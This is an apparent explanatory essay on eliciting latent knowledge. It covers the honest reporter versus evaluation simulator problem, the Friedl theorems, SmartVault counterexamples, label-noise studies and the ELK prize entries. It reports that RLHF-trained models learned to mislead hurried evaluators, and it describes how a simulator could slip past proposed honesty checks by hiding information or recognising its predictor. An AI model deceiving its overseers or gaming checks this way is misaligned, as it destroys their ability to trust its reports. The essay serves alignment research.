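| Code | Chance that it is correct | Chance that the engineer approves it | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
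| Ordinary, works (training) | 98% | 98% | correct | correct |
| Ordinary, visible bug (training) | 1% | 1% | incorrect | incorrect |
| Adversarial, hidden bug (later) | 5% | 97% | incorrect | correct |

The percentages in the training rows match because the engineer is always right about ordinary code, so rewarding the truth favours the same answers as rewarding agreement with the engineer. Over 1,000 adversarial pieces of code like the one in the last row, the honest reporter would answer correctly about 950 times and the simulator about 50 times. If the engineer were still giving rewards, the simulator would earn about 970 of them and the honest reporter about 30.

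Theorem 5.2 has three premises:

1. The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some in at least one other situation.
3. The training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

The conclusion is that the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

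The proof uses a hypothetical agent that has a correct model of the world and matches the evaluator as well as possible in every situation, including those outside training. In training, the evaluator's most probable verdict is always the answer most likely to be true, so the agent's answers are optimal under both reward functions. This makes it robustly capable in training, and a strategy that may output any agent robustly capable in training may output this one. In a situation where the evaluator errs, the agent gives the evaluator's answer even though another is more likely under its own model.

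The theorem gives no probability that this will happen. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that definition, and most of the proof goes to showing that the simulator is optimal in training. A strategy that always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent if the developers couldn't know that it did. The theorem therefore limits only how sure developers can be about which agent training will produce.

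The paper's abstract states the result more strongly, saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem assumes a procedure that is indifferent among learners that fit the data equally well, so it does not establish this claim for a procedure known to prefer honest reporters among them. The paper also proves the stronger result that every robustly capable agent is a simulator when evaluators make predictable mistakes during training.

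#### The limits of the formal model

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so a question about *Y* refers to something in both of their models. Unlike an honest reporter in the SmartVault, the honest agent in the theorem therefore never has to translate between two sets of variables. This makes honesty easier, but developers still cannot be certain of getting it. The definition of honesty also depends on this assumption. If an AI's model had no variable for the diamond, there would be no most probable value for the AI to report, and the definition would not identify an honest answer.

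The model also assumes that the evaluator reasons from a correct picture of the world, which the authors call too optimistic. The model covers only questions about the value of a variable, not questions about what caused a fault. An honest answer is a single best guess, so an AI that is 51% sure gives the same answer as one that is 99% sure.

Friedl and colleagues describe the simulator as an agent with the wrong goal, which knows that the code is faulty and approves it anyway. In the SmartVault, a reporter might give the same kind of answer without using the predictor's knowledge about the diamond. Both would pass training and mislead the owner, but only the simulator needs to have a goal.

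Statisticians and economists already have ways to reward honesty. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating the probabilities she actually believes. But scoring her requires the true outcome, which the developers lack for the questions that matter most here. Other methods, such as certain auctions, get people to reveal what they privately know by making it profitable at the time. Training is harder, as Friedl and colleagues point out, because it has to produce an AI that stays honest later, when its answers bring no reward.

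### Labels from the person who planned the deception

A true label can differ from what someone who only watched the video would conclude. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get such labels, each meant to penalise the simulator.

In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. The operator labels the camera as tampered with.

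A learner that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, but an honest reporter gets it right if the predictor has detected the attack. The data now include cases that look fine to an observer but are labelled correctly, which the original training set could not include.

The counterexample is a better simulator, one that makes the best inferences it can from everything people understand about the world instead of imitating one observer. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and gives the right answer. It may still miss some attacks, because even unlimited care cannot uncover everything a person might do. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that nobody could decrypt in a reasonable time. But if the predictor also misses an attack, the honest reporter gets that case wrong too, so neither learner does better on it.

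The two learners would give different answers in a thought experiment where a stronger AI corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The AI does this by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't know. The predictor models the attack, so an honest reporter would reveal it. The simulator uses only human knowledge, so it would report that nothing was wrong. Human operators could not have supplied this example on purpose, because they would have needed to know the fact about transistors to plan it.

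### AI help for the person who labels

If human knowledge is the limit, AI systems might help people extend it. Christiano and colleagues mention several methods, including *debate*, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. The general idea is to divide a difficult task into smaller and smaller parts until people can judge each one directly. Such methods might fail or produce unsafe assistants, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they work as well as anyone could hope, so as to ask whether that would be enough.

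With such help, the operator could plan attacks that nobody would have understood before and label them correctly. A simulator limited to earlier human knowledge would get these cases wrong, however carefully it reasoned. For example, if the assistants had discovered the fact about transistors and explained it, the training data could now include a correctly labeled attack based on it.

The counterexample depends on how much computation it takes to acquire knowledge. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge without anybody having to understand it, but the assistants have to find knowledge that people can follow. The paper compares a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining system might need far more computation to train.

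The goal is a solution that costs only slightly more than training the system without it, since a higher cost would give developers a reason to skip the safeguard. Within that budget, the predictor may learn things the assistants cannot yet explain. A simulator that uses the best knowledge people could gain on the same budget would fit every label but still miss an attack based on what remains unexplained.

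This counterexample is weaker than the one about the operator. The paper describes such a gap in cost only as plausible, and leaves open the possibility that someone will show that people with AI assistants can learn whatever gradient descent can. A developer might also close the gap for a particular system by spending much more on explanations. The true labels would then cover more attacks, but the cost would no longer meet the paper's condition.

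### Adopting the best available model of the world

The last of the three proposals tries to remove the difference in efficiency. In *imitative generalisation*, a search procedure looks for the change to people's model of the world that would let them best predict events, penalising changes they consider improbable. An operator then adopts the improved model, uses it to run the vault and labels the results. The paper calls the method speculative, but again assumes that its technical problems have solutions.

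If this proposal worked, people could use the best model that the same amount of computation can find, instead of waiting for assistants to discover and explain each fact. Their labels would then cover attacks beyond the reach of the simulator that defeated the previous proposal.

But the best model for predicting pictures might not represent diamonds or robbers. It might describe the world in terms that have no simple relation to familiar objects, or use the word "diamond" for something else. An operator using it could predict the next video very well but would not know how to tell whether the diamond was still in the room, so the proposal would not produce reliable labels. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things into which a model divides the world.

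A model that described everything as vibrating strings would be an example, but the authors don't think such a neat difference is likely. They worry more about models whose workings have no tidy description in human terms. Parts of existing language models already look like this to researchers, although the authors think these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has yet identified.

They point out that people could still study the new model directly. They imagine aliens who give us the program that simulates our universe and a way to watch it run. Discovering its rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to everyday objects might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. However, the authors want to know how people would recognise the right match for any model they might receive.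 Until someone can explain that, the developers still have a model that predicts well and a search for a reporter that might find a simulator instead.

All three proposals replace the source of the labels with a better-informed one, and a learner can always fit the labels by predicting that source. The improvements still help. A simulator of a single careless observer would miss many attacks, while a simulator of all human knowledge, extended by AI assistants, would miss only what those people and assistants could not understand. If the labelling source would also be right in every case after training, predicting its answers and telling the truth would produce the same answers.

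*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a more recent proposal, describes training a language model under many levels of oversight quality so that it can relate its answers to the quality of the evaluator. Developers then ask the model to answer for an ideal evaluator. No such evaluator supplied any of the training labels, so the model has to extrapolate. It might extrapolate to the truth, or to the judgement of an excellent human evaluator who still makes some mistakes. Labels on cases that this human would judge correctly fit both possibilities, so they cannot determine which one the model learns.

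In a later post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano restates further proposals by four other researchers and gives one or two counterexamples to each, cases where he thinks it would fail.

### How likely is the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case in which it fails. They reject the strategy as soon as they can describe one such case, however improbable. One can object that this method reveals little about what training will usually produce. Engineers rely on many methods that would fail under some imaginable conditions, and developers can't judge how worried to be about a counterexample without knowing how probable it is.

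The authors give this objection some support. They find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. The equal-loss argument does not show that the simulator is a more likely result than the honest reporter.

Their main reply is that a method that relies on people being able to outsmart an AI may work until the AI overtakes them in some important area, and then fail quickly. Developers might get no clear sign beforehand, because a simulator gives correct answers wherever people can check. If AI progress were fast, developers might have too little time to find another method. The authors therefore prefer a strategy that works for any predictor to one that depends on how a particular predictor thinks.

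They also defend the method as a quick way to do research. They can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one experimentally, and they can study problems that current models are too weak to show. Even if no strategy survives every counterexample, the failures help experimenters decide what to measure.

These are good reasons to study worst cases, but they do not make the worst case likely. The strongest part of the reply is the point about warning. Both learners would do well on checkable questions, so good results there cannot show that a learner is honest on the rest. Other evidence might, including evidence about which solutions training tends to produce. The reply also depends on the stakes. An occasional false report about a diamond might be acceptable in a building with other guards, but it would be much harder to accept from a system whose mistakes nobody could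 detect or reverse.

Christiano and colleagues reported that Christiano would give perhaps a 50% chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change their view of it. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary training would produce a simulator. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as open and offered no solution.

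The SmartVault report also describes what to do if people had to manage a powerful AI with little preparation. They would train many reporters with different methods and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one reported tampering. This makes sense because a human simulator doesn't raise an alarm that a person would not have raised. If most reporters call a plan safe and one describes hidden tampering, that one may be the only honest reporter, so a majority vote would be a mistake.

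This works only if at least one reporter is honest. The developers must also not train the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety, because an alarm would then no longer be a sign of honesty. The authors thought these measures might plausibly be enough for straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to run their own internal search for good plans.

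## What wrong labels teach

A wrong label does little harm if nothing in the training data predicts it. Suppose two clerks label the same 1,000 pictures of a handwritten 1, and each writes "7" on 100 of them. The first clerk slips at random, while the second writes "7" whenever the 1 has a long upstroke. A learner trained on the first clerk's labels learns that every kind of 1 is usually labeled "1", so it answers "1" for all 1,000. A learner trained on the second clerk's labels learns that a 1 with a long upstroke is always labeled "7", so it gets those 100 wrong.

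More pictures would help the first learner, because the correct label would stand out more clearly from the slips, but they would only make the second learner surer of the clerk's rule.

Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on the learner. If the second learner saw the pictures too blurrily to make out an upstroke, the label "7" on about 10% of 1s would look random to it, and it would answer "1" every time. A learner that sees more detail can therefore reproduce mistakes that a weaker learner would not.

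### How much random error a network tolerates

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) measured how well neural networks cope with random errors in their training labels. For each correctly labelled picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 randomly labelled ones. With 100 added, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, because about ten of the random labels are right by chance, and each of the nine wrong digits appears about ten times. Their best network still identified 91% of correctly labelled test pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

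Each wrong label pushes the network's weights in a slightly wrong direction, but random labels push in all directions and roughly cancel. With *m* categories and α random labels for each correct one, the average loss is proportional to

−log *p*<sub>true</sub> − (α/*m*) Σ log *p<sub>k</sub>*,

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the network gives to category *k*. The first term rewards the right answer and the second rewards spreading the probability evenly. With ten categories and α = 20, the loss is lowest when the network gives the true digit a probability of 14.3% and every other digit 9.5%. The network is very unsure, but its top answer is correct.

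This tolerance requires more data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The networks still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result for errors spread evenly over the wrong categories. With *K* categories and unlimited data, certain networks become as accurate as any classifier can be if the error rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten categories the limit is 90%, the rate at which each wrong label becomes as common as the correct one.

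In the 2017 experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular picture. The second clerk breaks this condition. He labels 90% of all 1s correctly but mislabels every 1 with a long upstroke.

### The dispute over human raters

Yudkowsky argues that human raters resemble the second clerk. In a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he says their errors are regular and predictable enough to describe briefly. As in his strawberry example, the best prediction of the ratings would include these errors, and a system that maximised the ratings would favour cases that people rate too highly.

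Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* weighs this claim against the label-noise experiments. Simplicia, the more hopeful of its two characters, finds it plausible that systematic errors in human rewards favour gaming the training process. But she knows that networks can learn MNIST from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, so she asks why biased ratings should lead to death rather than a small loss of performance. The conversation is interrupted before Doomimir, the pessimist, answers.

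One reader pointed out in the comments that the correct label in the MNIST experiments was always at least tied for the most common. When the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, as expected if two answers had equal support. On this reading, the experiments give no reason to expect a learner to be right about any kind of case that raters usually get wrong.

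Another commenter objected that a rater who mislabels a digit in a large minority of cases is also making a simple, predictable error, so if Yudkowsky were right, the damage should have grown steadily well before the tie. The first commenter replied that the test counted only the network's top answer. If 20% of 1s have the label "7", a network can learn that proportion exactly and still answer "1" every time. If it instead chose at random according to its probabilities, it would answer "7" for about a fifth of the 1s.

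The reply explains most, but not all, of the result. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy fell as random labels increased, even though the correct label stayed the most common. The most likely reason is that the networks had too little data to average out the errors.

The commenters also disagreed about OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. One commenter estimated from the charts that the weak model was right about 60% of the time on language tasks, and that the strong model departed from about 10% of the weak model's right answers and repeated about 70% of its wrong ones. By that estimate, 6% of the strong model's answers were new errors and 28% repeated the weak model's errors. Another commenter replied that some of the questions were simply hard, so the strong model might have missed them even with perfect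 labels. Stronger models also repeated fewer of the weak model's mistakes, which supports Simplicia's position. However, in a variant where the mistakes were easy to predict, the strong model copied them heavily.

### What models learned from hurried evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the errors of real people. They trained language models on rewards that imitated human judgement, then compared how well people judged the models' answers before and after this training.

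In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

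For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule's correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 between the evaluators and the truth.

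| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved an answer | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators judged wrong answers to the same questions each time.

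Random mistakes could make evaluators wrong as much as half the time on a choice between two answers, but not reliably more often than that. The 58.5% therefore suggests that training had produced arguments that tend to mislead people, although 250 questions is a modest sample.

The programming results show how an incorrect program can pass an evaluator's checks. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made evaluators rely more on their tests and less on reading the program.

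Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward to check whether training itself caused the problem. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose far less, which supports the view that the flawed reward was the cause. The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading task, because the true reward depended only on the chosen answer and gave the model no reason to improve its arguments. Many evaluators found those arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure.

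The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their errors. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people, though with ten programmers the last result is barely significant. The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion weights each, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

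A model can drift towards persuasive arguments simply because they earn more reward, so these results do not show that the models represented the evaluators or knew that their answers were wrong. The researchers also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than chance on the model trained with human-like rewards. It may have measured the wrong signal, or the model may have had no internal sign of the error.

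### When every capable agent is a simulator

Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for imperfect labels. If the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1).

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true. With *E* for the verdict and *Y* for the truth, the condition is

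argmax<sub>*y*</sub> Pr(*E* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≠ argmax<sub>*y*</sub> Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes),

where argmax<sub>*y*</sub> means "the value of *y* with the highest probability".

An engineer who misjudges 30% of all programs at random makes no learnable mistakes, because even when the agent can see whether a program works, the engineer's most likely verdict is the right one. A second engineer is nearly always right but approves 60% of the programs with faults that appear only with very large numbers. These mistakes are learnable, even if such programs are very rare, because an agent that recognises such a fault knows that the program is probably wrong and that the engineer will probably approve it.

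In the proof, an agent earns a reward only by matching the verdict, so a robustly capable agent gives the most likely verdict. An earlier theorem implies that such an agent also has an accurate model of its environment. It therefore considers a different answer more likely to be true than the one it gives, which makes it dishonest.

In the label-noise experiments, learning failed once a wrong label became as common as the correct one. Friedl and colleagues use the same threshold but apply it separately to each kind of case that the agent can recognise. An evaluator that is right 99.9% of the time overall can therefore still fail to meet the threshold for some kinds of case.

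Much of the theorem's strength comes from its definition of "robustly", which makes no allowance for an agent that falls even slightly short of the highest possible reward. Suppose the second engineer judges 10,000 programs, five of which have the fault she tends to miss. She approves three of those five and judges the other 9,997 programs correctly.

| | Rewards on the other 9,995 programs | Rewards on the five faulty programs | Total |
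|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 9,995 | 2 | 9,997 |
| Evaluation simulator | 9,995 | 3 | 9,998 |

The honest reporter falls short of the definition by a single reward. Most developers would be delighted with it, and ordinary training could easily stop at a learner that falls further short. The theorem proves that honesty is not the best possible policy under these rewards, but not that training will find the best one.

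The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent does after training. An agent could copy the engineer's blind spot for large numbers and tell the truth about everything else. It would earn all 9,998 rewards and so satisfy the theorem, but it might not repeat the engineer's later mistakes about other kinds of fault.

### An error budget

Whether a few errors are enough to favour the simulator depends on how a training procedure weighs simplicity against fit. We can compare the two by measuring both in bits. Each learner's score is the length of its description plus the information needed to correct its predictions of the labels, and the rule selects the learner with the lowest score. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, and all the numbers below are illustrative.

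Suppose the simulator takes *B* more bits to describe than the honest reporter, because it needs a model of the evaluator. Suppose also that each systematic error costs the honest reporter *c* bits and the simulator nothing. The two are equal when the number of errors is

*n* = *B*/*c*.

If the honest reporter gives a false answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, a label with that answer adds log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 10 bits, to its loss. If *B* is 10,000 bits, the learner switches to the simulator after about 1,000 errors. Random errors don't count towards this total, because the simulator can't predict them either.

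| Number of labels | Systematic errors that tip the choice | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% |

The limit is on the number of errors, so the error rate that developers can tolerate falls as they collect more data. A developer who responds to bad labels by gathering more labels of the same quality makes training more likely to favor the simulator.

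However, a learner that copies only particular mistakes may take fewer bits to describe than either. If the 1,000 errors follow five patterns, and each pattern takes 200 bits to describe, an honest reporter with five exceptions needs only 1,000 extra bits. The full simulator needs 10,000, so it would have the shorter description only if the evaluator had more than 50 such patterns. On these assumptions, which description is shorter depends on how many different kinds of mistake the evaluator makes. If all 1,000 errors were the same mistake, the learner would learn little from them beyond that mistake.

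In an appendix to their report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues consider much stricter limits. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they would accept an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. For a billion examples, they discuss a rate of 1 in a billion. Both rates allow about one error or fewer in the whole training set. This caution makes sense for developers who don't know *B*, since a simulator that needs only five extra bits would win after a single 10-bit error.

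If *B* is zero or negative, the simulator is at least as simple as the honest reporter, and even perfect labels do not favour the honest reporter. This is partly why Christiano and colleagues treat data errors as a secondary problem. They argue that a training method that favours the honest reporter with perfect labels will also favour it when the labels contain few enough errors. Nobody can say how many errors that allows until such a method exists.

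### Repairing the labels

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within the budget. The simplest is to compare answers instead of training the learner to reproduce people's answers exactly. Developers could generate an alternative to each of the learner's answers and penalise the original only if a person finds it unambiguously worse. An honest answer should then rarely be penalised, even when it differs from what the person would have written. When the learner must reproduce answers exactly, a simulator can get a lower loss by predicting the somewhat arbitrary ways people choose words and express doubt.

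Probabilities are harder to judge this way. A reporter that gave the diamond a 10% chance of still being in the vault is not clearly wrong if the diamond is there. The proposed solution is to draw many possible outcomes from the predictor's forecast and ask the reporter about each one. Each answer is then yes or no, and the share of yeses gives the probability.

Another proposal trains an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement could be mistaken. Only confident mistakes penalise the honest reporter, so the critic succeeds if it makes the person unsure enough to give no label. The remaining confident labels would be fewer but more reliable. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's task to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude. But the critic must use that knowledge, and if it learned from people's approval of its criticisms,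 it might raise only doubts that people already find plausible.

Developers could also reduce the number of labels they need, which would leave fewer chances for error. But a method that speeds up learning might favour the simulator. For example, a reporter that shares weights with the predictor may learn faster by reusing the predictor's model of people.

Finally, developers could focus on the labels that matter most. Checking a billion labels with extreme care would be too expensive, but a few of them may determine whether training produces the honest reporter or the simulator. To find these, developers would take some cases where the two disagree and estimate how much each training example affects the model's answers to them. They could then relabel or remove the most influential examples.

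This should work well for an isolated accident such as the banana peel in Yudkowsky's example. It would help less with the programs Wen and colleagues studied, where many evaluators relied on the same kind of simple test. When a mistake is that common, no single label has much influence, and a second evaluator may well repeat it. Christiano and colleagues are most hopeful when training already leans towards the honest reporter, because then only a very small part of the data supports the simulator.

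## Which rule training selects when the data do not decide

The line *y* = *x* and the curve *y* = *x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x* both pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but at *x* = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. A program cannot use the three points to choose between them. Whatever makes it choose one over the other is its *inductive bias*.

Developers can add a bias on purpose with a *regulariser*, a penalty on some property of a rule other than its errors. Training then minimises

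loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients. The line scores 1 and the curve scores 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. Both have zero loss, so with λ = 0.1 their totals are 0.1 and 1.9, and the program picks the line. If the process behind the points was really the curve, the program picks the wrong rule, and it does so every time.

When every label is correct, the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator are like these two rules. Training will favour the honest reporter only if the training procedure is biased towards it over the simulator. Neural network training has biases even without a deliberate penalty, because the network's design, its starting weights and gradient descent make some rules easier to reach than others.

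### Why either reporter could cost less

The argument for expecting training to produce an honest reporter is that the SmartVault's predictor has already computed what happens to the diamond, so the reporter only has to find that result and put it into words. A simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons from a video, and has to run it for even the simplest question.

However, the model of a person has a fixed size, while the translation may grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. A reporter that simulates a person could also borrow the predictor's own model of people, but Christiano and colleagues treat this as the lesser problem, because preventing it would not stop the reporter from building its own model of a person, which might still be smaller than the translation.

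In their Game of Life example, people infer objects from the total number of live cells in each large block. The simulator needs people's rules for how objects behave, such as that one object moves diagonally and another moves in a straight line at twice the speed. The honest reporter needs the exact pattern of cells behind each object.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's rules take 10,000 bits to write down and a pattern takes one bit per cell. For five objects of 100 cells each, the honest reporter needs 500 bits, far fewer than people's rules take. For five objects of a million cells each, it needs 5 million bits, but a rule such as "it moves diagonally" is the same length as before. The honest reporter's computation time also grows faster than that of people's reasoning, because it must check every cell of a pattern, whereas people who deal with larger objects would also count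 cells in larger blocks.

This establishes that translation can be more complex, not that it usually is. A huge pattern with a regular structure might have a short description. One of the approaches that Christiano and colleagues find most promising would avoid storing the pattern. The reporter would instead store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search the predictor's model for whatever fits them. But a simulator's answers about diamonds also fit everything people believe about diamonds, so the search needs another condition to exclude the simulator.

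### Penalties meant to favour honesty

Christiano and colleagues tried several regularisers, each aimed at something the simulator has to do and the honest reporter does not.

Developers could penalise complicated reporters, for example by keeping the weights small or stopping training early. They could also train a separate reporter for each question, so that an honest one needs to translate only a few concepts while a simulator still needs most of its model of a person. These methods can fail if the predictor describes the world at a very low level. To count the people in a room, an honest reporter might have to translate from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid bodies. Each added level makes the translation longer without changing the simulator, so a complexity penalty can end up favouring the simulator.

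**Computation time.** Looking up an answer should be quicker than reasoning like a person. But if the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, an honest reporter may have to process many of them, which could take a long time even if each step is quick. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as much weaker than the one about complexity, because an honest reporter can reuse the predictor's own reasoning, and that advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger. The simulator can match the honest reporter's speed only if the training cases require fairly easy reasoning from people. Developers might therefore find training cases that are hard for the simulator and easy for the honest reporter, though a case such as an encrypted message could be too hard for both.

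Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator also needs the predictor to compute the rip, because the rip affects what the owner will believe. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on *downstream* variables, the ones the predictor computes last.

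A more careful thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged it, the predictor can already infer that the owner will see a diamond, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it proves either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will believe it is. In this case it answers "safe" before the honest reporter has an answer.

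Developers could penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. An honest reporter translates the way one particular predictor stores facts, so its answers would be nonsense if the predictor stored them differently. A simulator would incur the penalty because it reads only the videos and the actions, and so would work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as it might if it consisted of a few simple laws of physics.

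Answers that look reasonable one at a time may form a suspicious pattern. Suppose the predictor has learned that a certain way of accessing the vault's memory helps to corrupt the camera, but people don't know this. When the vault accesses its memory this way, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and defence equally likely and thinks either one alone is enough to explain the picture.

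A simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25% of cases, a successful defence in about 25%, and almost never both. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases. An honest reporter's answers do not show this gap, so developers could penalise reporters whose answers do.

A simulator could escape the penalty by adjusting its answers until the gap disappeared. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong, but not everything the predictor knows. A model twice the size of the person's might be enough, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

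### The prize entries of 2022

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. An entry could win by surviving the counterexamples known at the time, so a prize did not mean that the problem was solved. Most entries explored approaches that the centre had already considered.

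One winning idea was to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a thief might make a series of attempts, raising a fake screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so an honest reporter describes them almost identically, whereas a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is how similar the predictor's internal states are. This measure fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes the situation it describes.

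Another winning idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Honesty might be the easiest rule for the first reporter to learn, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The centre notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system which becomes honest early in training will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of forecasting, such as following moving objects in the Game of Life as well as single cells. The honest reporter then needs a whole new translation at once, and a simulator for the new part may be easier to learn. The resulting reporter would be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

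The other main families met similar objections.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How a simulator could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Honest answers differ between two worlds that look the same on camera | It uses the state as a random number to choose among stories that fit the picture |
| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's state | True answers carry useful information | It hides information in its choice of words or in invented details that nobody can check |
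| Penalise reporters that are easy to turn into predictors of human behaviour | A simulator contains a model of a person | It contains the model in scrambled form |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression may discard what a simulator needs | The compression step simulates the person and stores the conclusions |
| Alter the predictor so that one answer changes, then check the other answers | Honest answers correspond to real parts of the predictor | It reads the alteration as a coded question and simulates a person's reply |

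Several of these counterexamples work only if simulation is much simpler or faster than translation, and some need further assumptions that the Alignment Research Center calls pessimistic. The entries therefore narrowed the conditions under which training would select a simulator. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks meet those conditions.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

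Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition set, for example, the labels for Bob mark a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

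The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activity. In the main experiment, they trained a probe on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe could fit the training data by tracking either one. This is a small-scale version of the ambiguity between the two reporters.

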